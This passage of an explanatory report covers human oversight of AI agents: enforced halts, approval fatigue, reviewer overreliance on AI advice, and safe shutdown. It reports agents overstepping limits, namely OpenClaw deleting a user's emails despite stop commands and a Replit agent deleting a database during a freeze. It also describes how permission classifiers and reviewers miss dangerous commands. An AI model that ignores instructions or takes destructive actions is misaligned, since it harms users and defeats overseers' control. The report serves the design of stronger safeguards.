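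| Type of harm | Incidents with a missing element | Authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 139 | 128 (92%) | 11 |
| Societal | 143 | 129 (90%) | 14 |
| Informational | 286 | 236 (83%) | 50 |
| Physical | 64 | 13 (20%) | 51 |

Perez gives COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, as one example of missing authority. American courts kept using its scores for years after journalists had documented racial skew in them. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it. Of the 51 cases labelled physical, which lacked technical means, 15 involved vehicles, but 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly with self-harm or bad medical advice.

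The figures on missing elements are less reliable than those on what stopped the system. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system for about 80 per cent of incidents, but on what could have stopped it for only about 60 per cent. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five. He also chose to count harm from AI-made content on online platforms, such as deepfakes, as a lack of authority. Someone who thinks that reliable screening of such content is technically impossible would move many of those cases to the last column, which would shrink the contrast with physical harm.

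The database also contains only what people reported. A gate that blocks a fraudulent payment rarely makes the news, so the 80 per cent figure isn't the share of all dangerous AI actions that nobody stops. The database also wouldn't normally record a supplier who went unpaid because a gate halted a genuine invoice. Perez's study therefore can't show how much harm halts do, although it does show that they are often missing when harm occurs.

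### Telling an agent to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her email. Huang recounts that she asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. The agent started deleting messages anyway, and continued after she sent it commands to stop from her phone. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in a post quoted by PC Gamer. She ended the program on the computer running it.

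Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during "context compaction", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). This is her own explanation, not the finding of an investigation. Compaction condenses a long conversation to fit within the amount of text a model can handle. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same setup had worked on a test inbox for weeks, which had earned her trust.

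Yue's original instruction and her later commands were all messages that the agent was supposed to read and obey. An enforced halt works whether or not the agent obeys. Das says a failed check must prevent the action, not just raise an alert while the action goes ahead. Yue could have let the agent read and label her email but not delete it, with a separate program holding each deletion until she approved it. After compaction, the agent would have kept asking to delete messages, but none would have been deleted. Ending the program was also an enforced halt, but it came late and stopped everything the agent was doing.

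The Replit agent described earlier shows the same weakness, because its freeze was only a written instruction. The user had written his main limits in capital letters, but the agent still deleted his database during what it later called "an active code and action freeze" (quoted by Wang and colleagues).

Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents involving AI agents and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is set up as well as on the model. They drew partly on the database that Perez used, so the two studies aren't independent. Their conclusion still suggests a test for accounts payable. The company can delete the sentence "never pay without approval" from the assistant's instructions and try to send a test payment. If the payment goes through, the company was relying on that instruction and had no halt in place.

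### Approving without judging

An enforced halt protects nobody if the person who lifts it doesn't check first. Critics of human approval often mention that people accept 93 per cent of an agent's permission requests, and Das argues that someone who approves at that rate isn't really authorising each act. The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and is the share of permission prompts that users of the company's coding agent accept. The article doesn't report how many of those requests deserved approval. By August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97 per cent.

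Neither figure proves that the users were careless. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 97 per cent. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 30 at random also approves 97 per cent, but on average stops only about one dangerous request.

A low approval rate doesn't prove that people are careful. In the preregistered experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system gave correct advice 75 per cent of the time. Participants rejected its advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, but more than two-thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. They also accepted about 61 per cent of the wrong advice. At best, their answers were right in 63.9 per cent of trials, so they would have done better by always accepting the advice.

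To find out whether reviewers are looking, someone has to give them a request they should refuse. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks with its agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, but the testers didn't know that. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. About 17 per cent of those who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

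Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used these results to justify replacing most prompts with its automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were also working on a practice project and may have taken less care than they would with their own code. But even if real users caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

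Another explanation, besides fatigue, is that people tend to believe what an AI system tells them. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. Participants could consult an AI assistant that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted it followed its correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its advice.

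Unlike the participants, a finance manager isn't solving puzzles and can ask someone to ring the supplier. But expertise only partly protects people from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build the radiologists' trust, much as the test inbox built Yue's.

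### More than 24 hours of review a day

Reviewers also need time to clear the queue. The hypothetical check that screened all 10,000 of a company's daily actions halted 246.5 of them, including both justified and false halts. If each review takes six minutes, the reviews take 24.65 hours in total, or just over three eight-hour shifts without breaks.

Three full-time reviewers would fall 39 minutes behind every day. After 20 working days, about 130 halted actions would be waiting. Six minutes per action is optimistic for a case like the supplier payment, where a clerk has to find the original contract, call the supplier and wait for the right person.

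If the company employs only two reviewers, they have to average less than four minutes a case to keep up. They can't read much faster, so they will probably save time by skipping the phone call. The log then shows an on-time release by an authorised person, and nobody can tell from it that the reviewer relied on the email.

The company might instead share the queue among a dozen managers. Each would get about 20 cases a day, or two hours of work on top of a full-time job. The register would list a current employee with enough authority for every payment, and the gate would accept all of them. But managers without two hours to spare would be owners in name only. Dan Leiva, an AI adviser quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, compares such arrangements to asking people to sign a form that nobody reads.

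Other staff will go around the process. A manager with an angry supplier on the phone messages a clerk to "just pay it", and the clerk makes the payment on the bank's website. Many users of coding agents already do something similar by removing checks that interrupt them. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of Claude Code's users have either switched permission prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about a kind of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Some of these users may be working in an isolated copy where mistakes don't matter, so removing the prompts isn't necessarily reckless.

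Informal payments are worse than hurried releases because the log records no halt, reason or owner for them. They also shorten the queue, which makes the process seem to be working better.

Extra time alone may not produce better decisions. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, half of the participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. PsyPost reports that the limit generally lowered their accuracy, but people continued to rely heavily on the assistant. A reviewer who trusts the assistant could spend ten minutes on a payment and still approve it for the reason the assistant gave.

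Reviewing work instead of doing it can also erode the knowledge that reviewers need. Fern Halper, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that as AI agents take over junior staff's work, those staff no longer learn the processes well enough to resolve difficult exceptions. This is her opinion, not a measured result, but it is plausible for accounts payable, because someone who has never processed an invoice by hand may not know what a normal one looks like.

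### When stopping is dangerous

Anyone can stop an escalator with a button. Perez contrasts this with a process plant, such as a refinery or chemical works, which needs a sequenced shutdown.

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat. It controls the flow of raw material into the vessel and cooling water around it. The supervisor's name disappears from the staff list, and a gate halts every command because the decisions have no owner. The material already in the vessel keeps reacting, and the system can't increase the cooling.

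An orderly shutdown would close the feed first, keep the cooling running until the reaction died down, and stop the pumps last. The halt has to start that sequence, and someone must have authorised the sequence in advance. If the temperature rises by two degrees a minute and the vessel becomes unsafe 30 degrees above normal, the staff have 15 minutes. Giving a deputy four hours to respond, which was reasonable for the supplier payment, would be far too long here.

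A bank can have the same problem without any machinery. Suppose an AI model screens 200,000 card payments a day for fraud and refers 1 per cent of them, or 2,000, to staff. The model then develops a fault and refers the wrong payments. Staff who can check 2,000 payments a day can't check all 200,000, so if the bank turns the model off without a replacement, it must either decline every payment, leaving customers unable to buy food or fuel, or approve every payment, including the fraudulent ones.

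Duffus and May call a kill switch without a tested fallback "an operational vulnerability rather than a genuine safety control". The bank could fall back on fixed rules, such as approving small payments to shops that the customer has used before and referring the rest to staff. It needs to test these rules before it depends on them, because if they refer 10 per cent of payments, staff will face 20,000 cases a day, ten times what they can handle.

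The bank may also be unable to turn the model off. Duffus and May point out that banks generally get their AI from other companies, and that the vendor often controls the off switch. A named owner at the bank has no real authority over the model unless the contract grants it.

Some risky services are easy to stop. In the survey of US banking professionals that Duffus and May cite, respondents ranked debt collection as the use of AI with the greatest risk of harming customers, about 10 percentage points ahead of lending. But a bank could usually pause automated collection calls for a day with little harm to anyone. The bank should therefore be much quicker to halt those calls than its fraud checks.

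### Which remedies have evidence?

Researchers have tested some remedies for these problems, though mostly on coding agents, puzzles and factual questions. The other remedies are based on engineering practice or plausible reasoning.

| Problem | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too many halts | Narrower triggers | Measured on a coding agent: far fewer false halts, but more misses |
| Reviewers follow wrong advice | Show evidence instead of a verdict; reward and inform reviewers | Controlled experiments, with partial success |
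| Approval without reading | Sampled review and planted cases | Planted cases reveal the problem; no proof here that they cure it |
| Releases that go out of date | Time limits | Software tests show that gates can block expired approvals |
| Stopping causes harm | Safe states and tested fallbacks | Engineering practice and practitioners' advice |
| The owner is away | Deputies with deadlines | Reasoning, and similar rules in older industries |
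| Decisions outside the process | Recorded overrides | Reasoning only |

Narrower triggers have the clearest effect on workload. If the hypothetical company checks only the 1,000 riskier actions, it gets about 62 halts a day, which take 6.2 hours to review. One person can do that in a shift, with time left for some phone calls. However, the company also misses about five more unsafe actions a day. Anthropic measured the same trade-off in its two-stage classifier, whose slower second stage removed most of the false halts but let more dangerous actions through.

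Anthropic saves its users more time by letting the agent look for a safer approach after a block. Sometimes the agent asks the user for permission instead, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Retrying works well when the agent has just picked a clumsy way to do a legitimate task. It would be a bad idea for payments, because a fraudster who had misled the assistant would get several attempts to find a version that passed. After a halt, the assistant should be able to gather evidence but not reword the payment.

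Reviewers' accuracy can also depend on what they are shown. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested different displays of an AI fact-checker's work, on cases where the AI wasn't confident. When people saw only the search results and selected evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent if the AI's hidden verdict was right. If the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0 per cent with the evidence and 61.5 per cent without it, so the evidence didn't mislead them. Some other displays helped more when the AI was right but lowered accuracy when it was wrong, and overall accuracy didn't improve.

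*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On 122 difficult questions, showing people the model's two most likely answers helped when the model was right but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. Giving people smaller parts of the question, without the model's answers, didn't produce this imbalance. A payment screen could apply both findings by showing the email, the old account and the record of the call, and asking which number the clerk rang and who answered. It shouldn't open with a recommendation to pay.

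Rewards and feedback also help. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost, people rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent, but still accepted most of it. The bonus and the feedback were offered together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them worked.

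Reviewers in accounts payable rarely get such quick feedback, because a fraud may take weeks to discover. The company could provide it by occasionally adding a fake invoice with an unconfirmed account to the queue, blocking payment on it, and telling the reviewer immediately whether she caught it. The company should use the results to improve the process and not to punish people, because reviewers who fear punishment will start rejecting genuine invoices to be safe.

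In sampled review, someone independent re-examines a few real releases, for example by ringing the supplier again. This takes little work and is good for detecting frequent lapses, but it often misses rare ones. If reviewers skip the phone call in one release out of ten, a random sample of 20 has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one such release. If they skip it in one out of a hundred, the chance is 18 per cent.

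The company could also limit how many cases anyone reviews in one sitting. The drop from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's study suggests this would help, but Anthropic didn't test a limit. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

No comparable evidence supports recorded overrides, but going without them is probably worse. If a director can authorise an urgent payment in ten minutes and has to give her reasons, the manager with the angry supplier is less likely to ask a clerk to pay through the bank's website. He will look for a workaround like that if an override takes two days.

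Deputies and fallbacks are easy to write down and then neglect, so the company should test them as it tests its reviewers. It can halt a test payment while the finance manager is on holiday and time how long the case takes to reach someone who can decide.
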